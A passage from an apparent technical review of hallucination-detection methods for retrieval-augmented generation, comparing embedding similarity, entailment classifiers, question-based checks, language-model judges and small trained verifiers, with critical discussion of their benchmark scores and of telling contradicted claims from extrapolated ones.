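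Marín expects embeddings to fail on answers that keep the right topic and frame but get a detail wrong, such as the claim that the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, covers deposits up to $500,000. To test this, the first version of the paper used 800 questions from TruthfulQA, a data set that pairs true answers with common misconceptions. One misconception is that the Sun's distance causes the seasons, when the cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Embeddings had an AUROC of 0.478, about what guessing would give.

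Marín's experiment on TruthfulQA shows that an answer's closeness to its question doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. TruthfulQA has no source passages, so Marín could measure only the angle between the question and the answer, which is half of the grounding index. The experiment therefore doesn't show directly that embeddings miss contradictions of a passage.

The index seems unlikely to detect a wrong number, even when the passage gives the correct one. If someone asks how many adults took part in the clinic's trial, answers of 120 and 210 would probably be about equally close to the passage, and about equally close to the question, so the index would barely distinguish them. Marín suggests that the index "can detect" a wrong deposit limit when the passage gives the correct one, because the answer is then unfaithful to the passage, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

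The March 2026 revision changed the TruthfulQA result. On 817 pairs of answers, the cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, so false answers tended to be closer to the question than true ones. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, which suggests that they contain information about truth. Marín attributes this to style, since TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged, while the false ones are short and unqualified.

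A second index in the paper needs no passage. It compares the direction from question to answer with the direction typical of well-grounded answers. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.76 in the first version. The revision used separate questions for calibration, and the AUROC fell to 0.535, which is not clearly different from chance.

The revision also weakened the case that this second index can detect invented content. The index scored 0.958 on 142 invented claims that Marín prepared, such as the claim that FDIC stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control", but only 0.581 to 0.695 on three data sets from other researchers.

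### Training embeddings on faithful and unfaithful answers

One reply to these results is that ordinary embedding models learn to group texts by topic, and that different training could teach them to separate faithful from unfaithful answers. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, tried this with RAGTruth. They formed triplets of a source a, a faithful answer p and an unfaithful answer n, and trained a small model to reduce the loss

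max(0, α + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

where d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine. The margin α was 1.0. If both answers are at a distance of 0.1 from the source, the loss is 1. It falls to 0 only when the unfaithful answer is at least 1.0 farther from the source than the faithful one, so the training pulls faithful answers toward the source and pushes unfaithful ones away.

Before training, the two kinds of answer had almost the same distribution of distances from the source. After training, the two distributions had clearly separate peaks. Ordinary embeddings therefore fail partly because of what they are trained for.

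The verdict came from a classifier, not from these distances. Yamada and Arase trained the classifier at the same time, and it takes the source and the answer together as input. The table compares it with GPT-4o as a judge and with the same classifier trained without the triplets. F1 here combines the precision and recall of the flags, using the same formula as in BERTScore.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
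|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, with triplets | 59.8% | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| Small classifier, without triplets | 78.3% | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 57.3% | 68.8% |

The triplets raised F1 by 2.7 points, but mainly by making the classifier flag more answers. With a larger base model, they made almost no difference (68.6% against 68.5%). The small classifier took 0.03 seconds per case and GPT-4o took about 2 seconds, which gives the classifier an advantage in a system that checks many answers. On news summaries, though, GPT-4o had a much higher F1 (63.6% against 41.4%).

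The classifier also had the benefit of training on other examples from the same data set. Since the labels were only faithful and unfaithful, the experiment doesn't show whether training helps detect contradictions specifically. A triplet loss with these labels pushes both contradicted and added claims away from the source, so even a classifier with a perfect score would not distinguish between them.

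### Comparing several answers with each other

Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) defend embeddings differently in *CHECKEMBED*. Their method has a model answer the same question several times and compares the embeddings of the answers. Consistently high similarity indicates that the model is confident, and low similarity suggests that it is making things up.

On WikiBio, the best version's scores had a rank correlation of 76.2% with human ratings of accuracy, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. But this result mostly concerns invented biographical details, which tend to change from one answer to the next. A model that misreads 120 as 210 every time would give very similar answers and so appear confident.

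Besta and colleagues had a model summarize legal articles and deliberately include between one and ten mistakes in each summary. The scores became clearly lower only when a summary had more than five mistakes, although a single mistake was enough in descriptions of scientific topics.

### Where similarity is useful

Similarity scores are good at catching answers that are about something else. Sinha's swapped answers came from other questions in the same broad topic area, and the checker caught nearly all of them without a false alarm. Similarity easily detects an added claim only if the claim changes the subject. In the migraine answer, a remark about the clinic's parking fees would probably stand out, but the one about its opening year is less likely to, because it concerns the clinic.

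Similarity can also help find the source sentence to check a claim against. A search for sentences similar to "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine" will return the source sentence that gives the number as 120. The same high similarity makes a threshold miss the contradiction, so another method has to compare the two sentences.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a checker along these lines. For each name, number or noun phrase in an answer, it selects the most relevant piece of evidence. It then combines word overlap and cosine similarity with a separate comparison of numbers. If N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase and N(e) the set in the evidence, the comparison is

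Con = |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

"210" and the passage's first sentence contain two distinct numbers between them and share neither, so the result is 0/2. For "120", the result is 1/1. The checker also subtracts a penalty when it detects a pattern that indicates a conflict, such as mismatched dates.

The number comparison catches the error that similarity misses, but it also rejects correct figures that have to be calculated from the passage. The passage supports "45% of the participants reported fewer attacks" but doesn't contain the number 45, so that sentence would also score 0. Jia and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 87.89% for a language model they fine-tuned on the checker's output, not for the scores themselves.

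Sinha suggests another combination, in which embeddings cheaply screen every answer and a language model checks only the flagged ones. This saves money only if the embeddings clear many answers, and the answers they clear are those most similar to the source. At the setting that catches 67% of HaluEval's errors, the language model would still have to check about 78% of the faithful answers, while a third of the unfaithful ones would never reach it. Such a filter would let through claims like the one about 210 adults. It is safer to run the second checker on every claim and use similarity to choose which source sentences it reads.

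## Classifiers trained on textual entailment

An entailment classifier compares a claim with a passage directly. It learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and it returns a probability for each label. It can therefore give different results for a claim that conflicts with the passage and one that only goes beyond it, even if both are worded much like the passage.

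### From two texts to three probabilities

Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *NLI to the Rescue*, write the calculation for a document d and a summary s as

P(y | d, s) = softmax(f(E(d, s)))

where y is one of the three labels, E is an encoder and f is a small network on top of it. It works as follows:

1. The program joins the passage and the claim into one sequence of tokens, with a marker between them.
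2. The encoder gives each token a vector and updates it several times, using the vectors of the other tokens in both texts. The vector for "210" in the claim can therefore come to reflect the "120" in the passage.
3. The small network turns the result into three scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃, for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
4. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

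Suppose the claim about 210 adults gets scores of 0.5, 1 and 4. The probabilities are then 2.8% for entailment, 4.6% for neutral and 92.6% for contradiction.

Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the label people chose for each pair. One popular classifier, a version of the DeBERTa model, was trained on 885,242 pairs, according to *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025).

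An embedding model condenses the passage into a vector without using the claim, so it may lose the detail needed to check that claim. An entailment classifier processes both texts together. It also distinguishes the passage from the claim, so it can learn that "120 adults with migraine" supports "adults" but not the other way round. Because its training pairs include separate examples of contradiction and neutral, it can learn that a changed number conflicts with the passage, while an opening year the passage doesn't mention only adds to it.

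A high neutral probability indicates extrapolation, not uncertainty. For example, probabilities of 5% for entailment, 90% for neutral and 5% for contradiction indicate a fairly confident verdict of extrapolated. Probabilities of 48%, 4% and 48% indicate that the claim is either supported or contradicted, but not which.

Badathala and colleagues tested how well the three labels work on summaries of news articles. A classifier with no training on summaries had an F1 of 0.75 across the three classes, and further training on summaries raised it to 0.81. Real summaries are probably harder, because the researchers made about two thirds of their contradicted examples by replacing a name in a correct summary with another name from the article, which creates a fairly obvious conflict. The classifier had trouble with summaries that contained both a contradicted and an added detail, since it could give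 each summary only one label.

### Long passages

Most training pairs consist of two sentences, while a source passage may run to several pages. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found in pilot experiments that classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Classifiers can also fail on short documents. In one of their examples, a classifier given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary all at once put the probability that the document entailed the summary at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

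Splitting the document into sentences makes the input more like the training pairs, but it can separate evidence that belongs together, such as the 120 and the 54 in the migraine passage.

Pronouns cause a related problem. The passage's second sentence, "After 12 weeks, 54 of them reported fewer attacks", doesn't show on its own whether "them" refers to adults, children or mice. A strict classifier given only this sentence would have to call the claim "54 adults reported fewer attacks" neutral, although the full passage supports it.

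One response is to use chunks of several sizes. HallDetect, a checker described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, for at most 31 chunks, and compares each claim with all of them. The large chunks keep related sentences together, and the small ones make a single relevant sentence easier to find. This should work well for a three-sentence passage, but in a long report, two facts that are far apart may share only the largest chunks, which the classifier handles worst.

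### Sentence-by-sentence scores

SummaC (Laban et al.) pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. The table shows the entailment probabilities for the example above.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
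| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support from any document sentence, and averages these values. The result is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3, or 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would be 0.985.

The column maxima show which sentence is at fault, but their average can hide the error. If nine sentences in a ten-sentence summary have a maximum of 0.98 and one has a maximum of 0.04, the average is 0.89. A system that needs to catch single errors should therefore also check the lowest column maximum.

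The maximum also depends on a single number, so one wrong probability can make an unsupported sentence look supported. A second version of SummaC uses the whole column. It counts how many document sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, and a small trained layer converts the counts into a score. This version reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six data sets, 5 points above earlier methods. Entailment classifiers applied to whole documents had earlier done little better than guessing, with 52% accuracy in one case.

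SummaC normally uses only the entailment probabilities. A contradicted sentence and an extrapolated one both produce a column of low numbers, so the method can't tell them apart.

### Why the most conflicting sentence can mislead

The obvious way to detect contradictions is likewise to keep the highest contradiction probability. Logically, this looks just as sound. If one sentence of a passage entails a claim, the whole passage does too, because further sentences can only narrow the set of situations in which the passage is true. For the same reason, a passage contradicts a claim if any one of its sentences does.

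The classifier treats both texts as descriptions of the same event, which they usually are in its training pairs. A sentence about a different event will almost certainly differ from the claim in some detail. This makes false support fairly rare, but it also makes the sentence look like a contradiction.

Suppose a longer passage about the clinic also mentions a pilot study, and the claim is "The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults". The probabilities here are invented.

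| Sentence in the passage | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic first tested the drug in 30 adults." | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| "In the main trial, it tested the drug in 120 adults." | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The highest entailment probability comes from the right sentence, and the highest contradiction probability comes from the wrong study. Such errors become more likely as the number of chunks grows. If each of 31 chunks had a 2% chance of producing a false contradiction, and these errors were independent, a supported claim would get at least one false contradiction 47% of the time. HallDetect's chunks overlap, so its errors are not independent and the real figure would be lower.

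HallDetect selects the two chunks independently and subtracts one probability from the other:

Score(c) = max P(entailment) − max P(contradiction)

The supported claim about 120 adults scores 0.94 − 0.92, or 0.02. An added claim on which every chunk is neutral might score 0.02 − 0.01, or 0.01. Oukelmoun and colleagues take a score near zero to mean that the claim is neither supported nor contradicted. That is wrong for the supported claim, which has strong evidence on both sides, though it is right for the added one. Keeping the two probabilities separate would avoid this error.

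HallDetect's method of scoring a whole answer makes small differences near zero matter even more. It subtracts the geometric mean of the claims' scores from 1 and flags the answer if the result exceeds 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is automatically 1. Suppose an answer has 19 well-supported claims that score 0.95 each and one added claim that the passage doesn't mention. If the added claim scores 0.01, the result is 0.24 and the answer passes, but if it scores −0.01, HallDetect flags the answer. The passage contains nothing on the added claim in either case, so the outcome depends on noise.

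Oukelmoun and colleagues report that, on three of four benchmarks, HallDetect did better than other checkers that use similarly little computation. Those benchmarks have labels only for whole answers, so the results don't show how often HallDetect is right when it treats a claim as contradicted.

Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 100-word chunks of scientific abstracts and also kept the highest contradiction probability. By itself, this signal detected spurious sentences in simplified texts with an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. Many spurious sentences presumably contradict nothing, so this is only weak evidence about how well the signal detects contradictions.

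A safer method is to take the contradiction probability only from sentences about the same event as the claim. When one sentence strongly supports the claim and another strongly conflicts with it, the checker should look at both again, because either they describe different events or the passage is inconsistent.

### Merging neutral with contradiction

Many systems start with three classes and report two. *CLATTER* (2025), a method that guides a language model through entailment decisions, notes that a binary check may group neutral and contradicted claims as "not supported". Badathala and colleagues merged the two classes to compare their classifier with older two-class systems.

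Test data often don't separate contradiction from extrapolation. Laban and colleagues combined six data sets, some of which record only whether a summary is consistent. One of the six did distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors, but they labeled both "inconsistent" because earlier work had found that most extrinsic additions were inaccurate. That is a reasonable argument for counting both as errors, but it doesn't show that they are the same kind of error.

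A binary verdict of supported or unsupported is enough to decide whether to withhold an answer, but an editor can't tell from it which repair a claim needs. A company also can't tell whether its system misreads documents or adds to them, which probably call for different fixes. Developers can train a model on three labels and later add the neutral and contradiction probabilities to get a binary score, but they can't recover the separate probabilities from a model trained on two labels.

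### Questions and answers as units

Even a short sentence can be too large a claim for a useful verdict. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, discuss a news article about a man who died during a measles epidemic. A post-mortem examination could not establish whether measles was the main cause, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. A model's summary stated that an inquest had opened into the death of a man "who died of measles".

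The claim "The man died of measles" is unsupported, but the man did die. The method of Cattan and colleagues, QASemConsistency, separates the two parts by turning each relation between a verb or event noun and one of its participants or circumstances into a question and an answer:

- Who died? A man. (Supported)
- How did someone die? From measles. (Not supported)
- What has been opened? An inquest into the death of a man. (Not supported)

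In the researchers' example, the summary produces 12 such pairs, 7 of them supported. When they instead split the same summary into ordinary short claims, only 1 of 5 was supported, because most mixed right and wrong details. Across 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had both supported and unsupported pairs.

Cattan and colleagues then had existing models judge the pairs. The best of three trained entailment classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 70% to 78%, depending on the type of text, and GPT-4o had 76% to 82%. Surprisingly, the question format seems to help. Turning the pairs into plain statements lowered the balanced accuracy of another language model, Gemma 2 9B, by 3 to 6 points.

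QASemConsistency has only two verdicts, supported and not supported, but its human annotators also divided the unsupported question-answer pairs into extrinsic and intrinsic errors. An error is extrinsic if the passage neither mentions nor implies the answer to the question, and intrinsic otherwise. This is close to the division that Maynez and colleagues made, and it differs from the division between contradicted and extrapolated claims in the same way. "From measles" is intrinsic because the article mentions measles, but the claim is extrapolated because the article leaves the cause of death open. If the summary had called the dead man a woman, the error would be extrinsic even though the article contradicts the claim.

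### Checks that ask the passage a question

Other methods compare a claim with the passage by generating questions from the claim, answering each one first from the claim and then from the passage, and comparing the answers. Laban and colleagues describe several older systems of this kind, which judge a summary consistent if few or none of the answers differ. *CLATTER* tests a version in which one language model does every step.

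These checks can give three verdicts if the program may also report that the passage has no answer.

| Question | Answer from the claim | Answer from the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many adults were in the trial? | 120 | 120 | Supported |
| How many adults were in the trial? | 210 | 120 | Contradicted |
| When did the clinic open? | 1988 | No answer | Extrapolated |

The rule is easy to explain to a reader, and the passage's answer also serves as a correction. The rule works only if the program can report that the passage has no answer. A program that always picks some phrase from the passage would make every added claim look contradicted. Different answers can also be compatible, such as "Salzburg" and "Austria" for where a person was born.

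Sometimes the question itself contains the error. For the summary about the inquest, one older system asked what officials had opened and adjourned after measles killed a man. It got the answer "an inquest" from both texts and accepted the summary, but the question presupposes that measles killed the man and that the inquest had already opened. Cattan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking about one relation at a time.

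The check is also likely to miss overgeneralized claims. When asked what the drug reduces, a program might well answer "migraine attacks" from both the claim and the passage, although the passage reports only what 54 people noticed. To catch the error, the check would need a question about how strong the evidence is.

### Giving a sentence its context back

Splitting an answer into sentences creates the same pronoun problem as splitting a passage. ContextCheck, built by Yin and colleagues, judges one sentence at a time but also receives the document and all the earlier sentences of the answer. It is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label each sentence as attributable, not attributable or contradicted. Of its 96,000 training examples, 14,000 came from sources the researchers had filtered for sentences that depend on earlier ones.

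To measure how much the context matters, Yin and colleagues also trained and tested a version without the earlier sentences. On summaries of city council meetings, this version had a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label) of 88.6%, compared with 92.2% for the version with context. The difference is smaller than one might expect, perhaps because the full document often shows what a pronoun refers to.

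The usual alternative is to have a language model rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "its" with the name of the phone. Rewriting with GPT-5 did not help ContextCheck on the council meetings, where it scored 93.5% with the rewritten sentences and 95.0% with the originals. (The 92.2% above is a stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if the model is right on both versions of the sentence.) Rewriting every sentence would also double the number of calls to a language model.

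ContextCheck beat other checkers of its size by more than 10 points on the council meetings and on broadcast interviews, but by less than 1 point on 14 standard benchmarks of single sentences. The large lead may partly reflect how the researchers made the data. The same process produced the training and test examples for meetings and interviews, and the test set kept only sentences on which four language models agreed about the label, which would have removed most ambiguous sentences.

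### Finding the error first and naming it afterwards

In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced HaluGate, which uses an entailment classifier only at the end. One model first classifies whether the user's question calls for a factual answer. A second model then marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, and HaluGate joins neighboring unsupported tokens into spans. The entailment classifier then compares each span with the source.

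In vLLM's example, a database record gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 meters, but the answer gives 1950 and 500 meters. The second model flags both details and the classifier labels them contradictions, which HaluGate treats as severe. A neutral span gets a lower severity and a warning that it is unverifiable. If the classifier finds that the source entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. The whole check typically adds 76 milliseconds. (vLLM calls these errors "extrinsic", although most papers would call a contradiction of the source intrinsic.)

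The classifier checks only what the token model flags, so it can remove false alarms and name the type of error, but it can't catch errors the token model missed. By itself, the token model had an F1 of 59% for unsupported tokens and missed nearly half of them. vLLM gives no corresponding figure for the complete system.

vLLM also tried a single model that assigned each token one of five labels, including supported, contradiction and fabrication. Its F1 was only 21.7%, and vLLM concludes that classifying tokens "simply cannot distinguish" why something is wrong. One failed attempt doesn't establish that. But it is plausible that a claim is a better unit for this decision than a token, since "1950" conflicts with nothing until it is part of a statement about when the tower was built.

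### The SciHal 2025 shared task

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams labeled claims as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable. The organizers took 488 research questions based on queries to Scopus AI, a research assistant from the publisher Elsevier. The assistant answered each question from up to 20 abstracts, and the organizers extracted 4,592 claims from the answers. A language model then introduced errors into 65% of the claims so that there would be enough of each type.

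The organizers' "contradiction" label is broader than "contradicted" in the logical sense. It includes claims that overstate a finding or omit an important condition, many of which are extrapolated under the strict definition. For example, one claim states that all water sources are likely contaminated with antibiotics, while the abstracts report contamination only in engineered aquatic environments. Its official label is contradiction, but the abstracts don't rule out contamination elsewhere.

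Eleven teams entered. The top three weighted F1 scores on the test set were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label is. Schopf and colleagues won by having three fine-tuned entailment classifiers vote. On the public half of the test data, their method scored 0.60, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, given only instructions, scored 0.43 and 0.49.

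These scores are low partly because the test set contains only claims on which a human expert and a language model had disagreed. Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025), who came second, report in *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims* that one of their methods had a macro-F1 of 86% on training claims where the expert and the model had agreed, and 60% on those where they had disagreed. The table compares the F1 for each label.

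| Comparison | Contradiction | Entailment | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert against another, disputed claims | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Prompted language model (Cao and colleagues), disputed claims | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned classifier (Galimzianova and colleagues), mixed claims | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

*From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) provides the last row, which shows how its classifier scored on 360 claims held back from the training data. These scores are higher mainly because the claims include undisputed ones. Unverifiable claims have the lowest F1 in all three rows.

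The classifier's most common error, accounting for 29 of its 88 mistakes, was to accept an unverifiable claim as supported. Only 14 mistakes confused contradicted claims with unverifiable ones, so the classifier was fairly good at telling the two apart once it had identified a claim as unsupported. It also accepted the claim about all water sources, as did the two other systems that Galimzianova and colleagues tried on it.

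Galimzianova and colleagues ranked fourth on the public leaderboard with a fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.58. They also tried a system that combined the cosine similarity of claim and abstract with the probabilities from an entailment classifier. It scored 0.34, or 0.51 after they fine-tuned the embedding model. The similarity features didn't make up for the lack of a fine-tuned classifier. But the comparison doesn't show that they lower the score, because the entailment classifier in the combined system wasn't trained on the competition's data.

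That training may also explain much of the gap between the classifiers and the prompted language models. Schopf and colleagues found that the official labels were inconsistent. When a claim contained information missing from the abstract, annotators sometimes marked it as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable, with almost identical justifications. A language model that follows the written definition loses points on such claims, while a classifier can learn the annotators' habits from thousands of examples. The classifier's advantage would probably shrink on a data set whose labels follow the definitions more closely.

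## Judges, trained verifiers and signals from inside the model

A language-model judge can work without training examples, because its prompt can define the three verdicts. It can also do arithmetic and use world knowledge, and in Sinha's experiments it separated faithful from unfaithful answers far better than embeddings did. But large models are expensive to run on every claim, so developers have trained smaller ones for the task. Other developers look for signs of error inside the model that wrote the answer.

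### Prompting a judge for one of three verdicts

In their main prompt, Yue and colleagues give the judge a role, a claim and its context, and ask for one of the three labels. They define the two kinds of error by what the judge can infer from the context.

Some runs added three worked examples, one for each label. The contradiction example is questionable because the claim places a city in the southeast of Buenos Aires Province and the reference places it in the east, and both could be true.

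Yue and colleagues also tried shorter prompts with the vocabulary of fact-checking, summarization and textual entailment. On answers from a search engine, ChatGPT was right 45.1% of the time with the main prompt and 61.7% with the entailment prompt, which offers the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" without defining them. They suggest that the model had seen similar tasks in training. These prompts changed only the wording of the task, whereas Valjakka and colleagues' later results show how much the stated criterion matters.

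The search engine was New Bing, which used GPT-4 to write answers with citations. The researchers wrote questions in 12 subject areas and labeled 242 pairs of an answer and a cited page. The table gives the F1 for each label in percent, averaged over the four prompts for the prompted models.

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 87.3 | 45.0 | 89.6 |
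| GPT-4, three examples | 85.2 | 53.3 | 88.9 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 61.2 | 20.6 | 53.3 |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 77.7 | 44.4 | 80.0 |
| RoBERTa (330 million parameters), fine-tuned | 47.2 | 25.2 | 62.3 |

GPT-4 recognized supported and extrapolated answers well but did poorly on contradictions, most often labeling them as supported. That is a worse mistake than labeling them extrapolated, because the contradiction then passes unflagged.

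Yue and colleagues examined the errors GPT-4 made when prompted without examples and found that it had overlooked a fine detail in 30.6% of them. In one case, the answer said that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The quoted reference gives no date and reports only one doctor's claims about tomatoes and a "tomato blend". GPT-4 accepted the answer, although the correct label was extrapolatory.

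Another 22.2% of the errors came from misunderstanding the task or the labels, as with the correct statement that Rockstar had not announced a release date for GTA 6. A further 13.9% came from failures of symbolic comparison, such as treating two different Amazon salaries as equal because they were close. In the remaining third, GPT-4 missed clues in the reference, possibly because it relied on prior knowledge. These percentages are consistent with a total of 36 errors, as is an accuracy of 85.1% on 242 cases, so each category contains only about 5 to 12 cases.

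GPT-4 was also grading answers it had helped to write, which may have biased the result in either direction. The study dates from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since, so its figures are a historical baseline and weak evidence of what a current judge can do.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa model detected contradictions much better on one test set than on the other. On the second set, which the researchers built by altering existing question-answering data, its F1 on contradictions was 54.6%, against 23.2% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt. On the New Bing answers, RoBERTa's F1 was 25.2%. It had trained on artificial contradictions made in much the same way as those in the second set, and had apparently learned to recognize that kind of error better than contradictions in general.

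### Newer judges on VeriGray

VeriGray, the benchmark from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Its annotators labeled about 63% of the sentences explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 11% fabricated and 8% out-dependent. They labeled only about 3%, or roughly 60 sentences, as contradicted.

The judge receives the document, the whole summary, the sentence to check and short definitions of the seven classes. It must break the sentence into basic facts before choosing a class. Under the instruction on overgeneralized claims, a sentence may be weaker or less certain than the document and still count as supported, but if any part of it is stronger, the judge should consider "fabricated".

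For the main comparison, the researchers left out the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact sentences and merged the other classes into faithful and unfaithful. The table shows some of the results in percent, with precision and recall calculated for unfaithful sentences.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 78.6 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 75.4 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
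| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 59.3 | 87.3 | 19.0 |
| Lynx 70B, trained verifier | 67.1 | 54.2 | 40.5 |
| Lynx 8B, trained verifier | 62.6 | 34.6 | 38.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained verifier | 61.8 | 55.2 | 27.7 |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. Even DeepSeek-R1, the best checker, missed more than a third of the unfaithful sentences. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that does not reason at length before answering, was usually right when it flagged a sentence but flagged very few.

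These scores are weak evidence of how well a checker detects contradictions, because only about 3 of every 14 unfaithful sentences are contradicted. A checker could miss all of them and still have a recall of 79%. In the paper's class-by-class comparison, DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-5 comes from fabricated sentences, the most common unfaithful kind.

All the judges had low F1 scores on out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. For out-dependent sentences, this is probably because the judges had no access to outside sources. Without information about what a green jacket means in golf, a judge can't determine whether a claim of six Masters wins is out-dependent or fabricated. The result for ambiguous sentences is less informative because the benchmark has fewer than 21 of them.

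*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* also considers a more modest use for a judge, where a system accepts only the sentences the judge labels explicitly supported and sends the rest to a person. With this approach, the error rate among accepted sentences fell but stayed above 5%, which is too high for many uses.

The annotators used five language models, including GPT-5, to find labels to recheck. This may have moved some labels toward GPT-5's verdicts, but it can't explain the lead of DeepSeek-R1, which was not among the five.

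### Training a small verifier

A small verifier is usually a compact language model fine-tuned on many pairs of a document and a claim, often labeled by a larger model. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how MiniCheck's developers used Llama 3.1 405B to create 35,000 training examples. For some, the large model started with a claim and wrote a document that spread the evidence over several sentences. For others, it started with a document written by a person and wrote claims about it. This teaches the verifier to combine evidence, which it needs to do to recognize that 54 of 120 adults is fewer than half. But MiniCheck has only two verdicts, so its output doesn't show whether a claim contradicts the document or adds to it.

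To build training data for a verifier with 4 billion parameters, *HalluGuard* uses Llama 3.3 70B to write one claim for each of 86,024 documents. Half of the claims are supported by the document, a quarter contradict it and a quarter add something to it. *HalluGuard* then gives both kinds of unsupported claim the same label, "hallucinated".

For HalluGuard's training data, a large model and a very small one each wrote a verdict with a justification for each claim. The developers kept a pair of responses only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models preferred its response. They then trained HalluGuard on the 75,360 remaining pairs to make the preferred response more likely than the other.

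On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinated claims, a recall of 77.7%. It also flagged 1,396 claims labeled as supported, so its precision was only 41%, but some of those may be hallucinations that RAGTruth's original labels overlooked. The results don't show how many of the 282 hallucinated claims HalluGuard missed were contradictions.

Written reasoning raised HalluGuard's balanced accuracy across 11 data sets from 67.6% to 75.7%. The developers plan to separate the two kinds of error in future work. Their training claims already came with that distinction, so a three-way version would be fairly easy to try.

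FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and gives an explanation with each verdict. Its training had three stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for 35,554 pairs from existing training data.
2. The researchers removed examples with a wrong verdict, examples whose explanation did not make the correct label more likely for the base model, and examples that did not help it on a varied set of other cases. They fine-tuned the base model on the 11,929 that were left.
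3. They trained the result further by reinforcement learning on another 16,714 pairs.

In the last stage, each output earned a reward of

R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

where each term is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct. The second is 1 if an untrained model reaches the correct verdict after reading the explanation, and the third is 1 if the output has the required format.

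The second reward encourages useful explanations but does not require them to name the right kind of error. For the claim about 210 adults, "The passage gives 120" and "The passage does not mention 210 adults" could both lead the untrained model to reject the claim, but only the first shows that the passage contradicts it. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but these grades do not show whether the explanations identify contradictions.

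FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4% across 12 test sets, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2, 80.7% for MiniCheck and 76.1% for GPT-4o. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, and GPT-5.2 did better on RAGTruth. The stronger argument for FaithLens is its cost, about $0.10 for 1,200 cases compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

Most recent work on these verifiers still reports only binary scores. Si and colleagues call two labels "standard practice" and explain that existing data sets have no shared system for finer labels. Verifiers have become better at finding unsupported claims since 2023, but binary scores don't show how much of the improvement is in detecting contradictions.

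Scores are also hard to compare between papers. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version averages 77.4% in *HalluGuard* and 80.7% in *FaithLens*, although the two papers use many of the same data sets. The first figure is balanced accuracy on the original labels, and the second is macro-F1 on a corrected version with one more data set. On VeriGray's summaries, the same MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 61.8%.

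### Checking each claim twice

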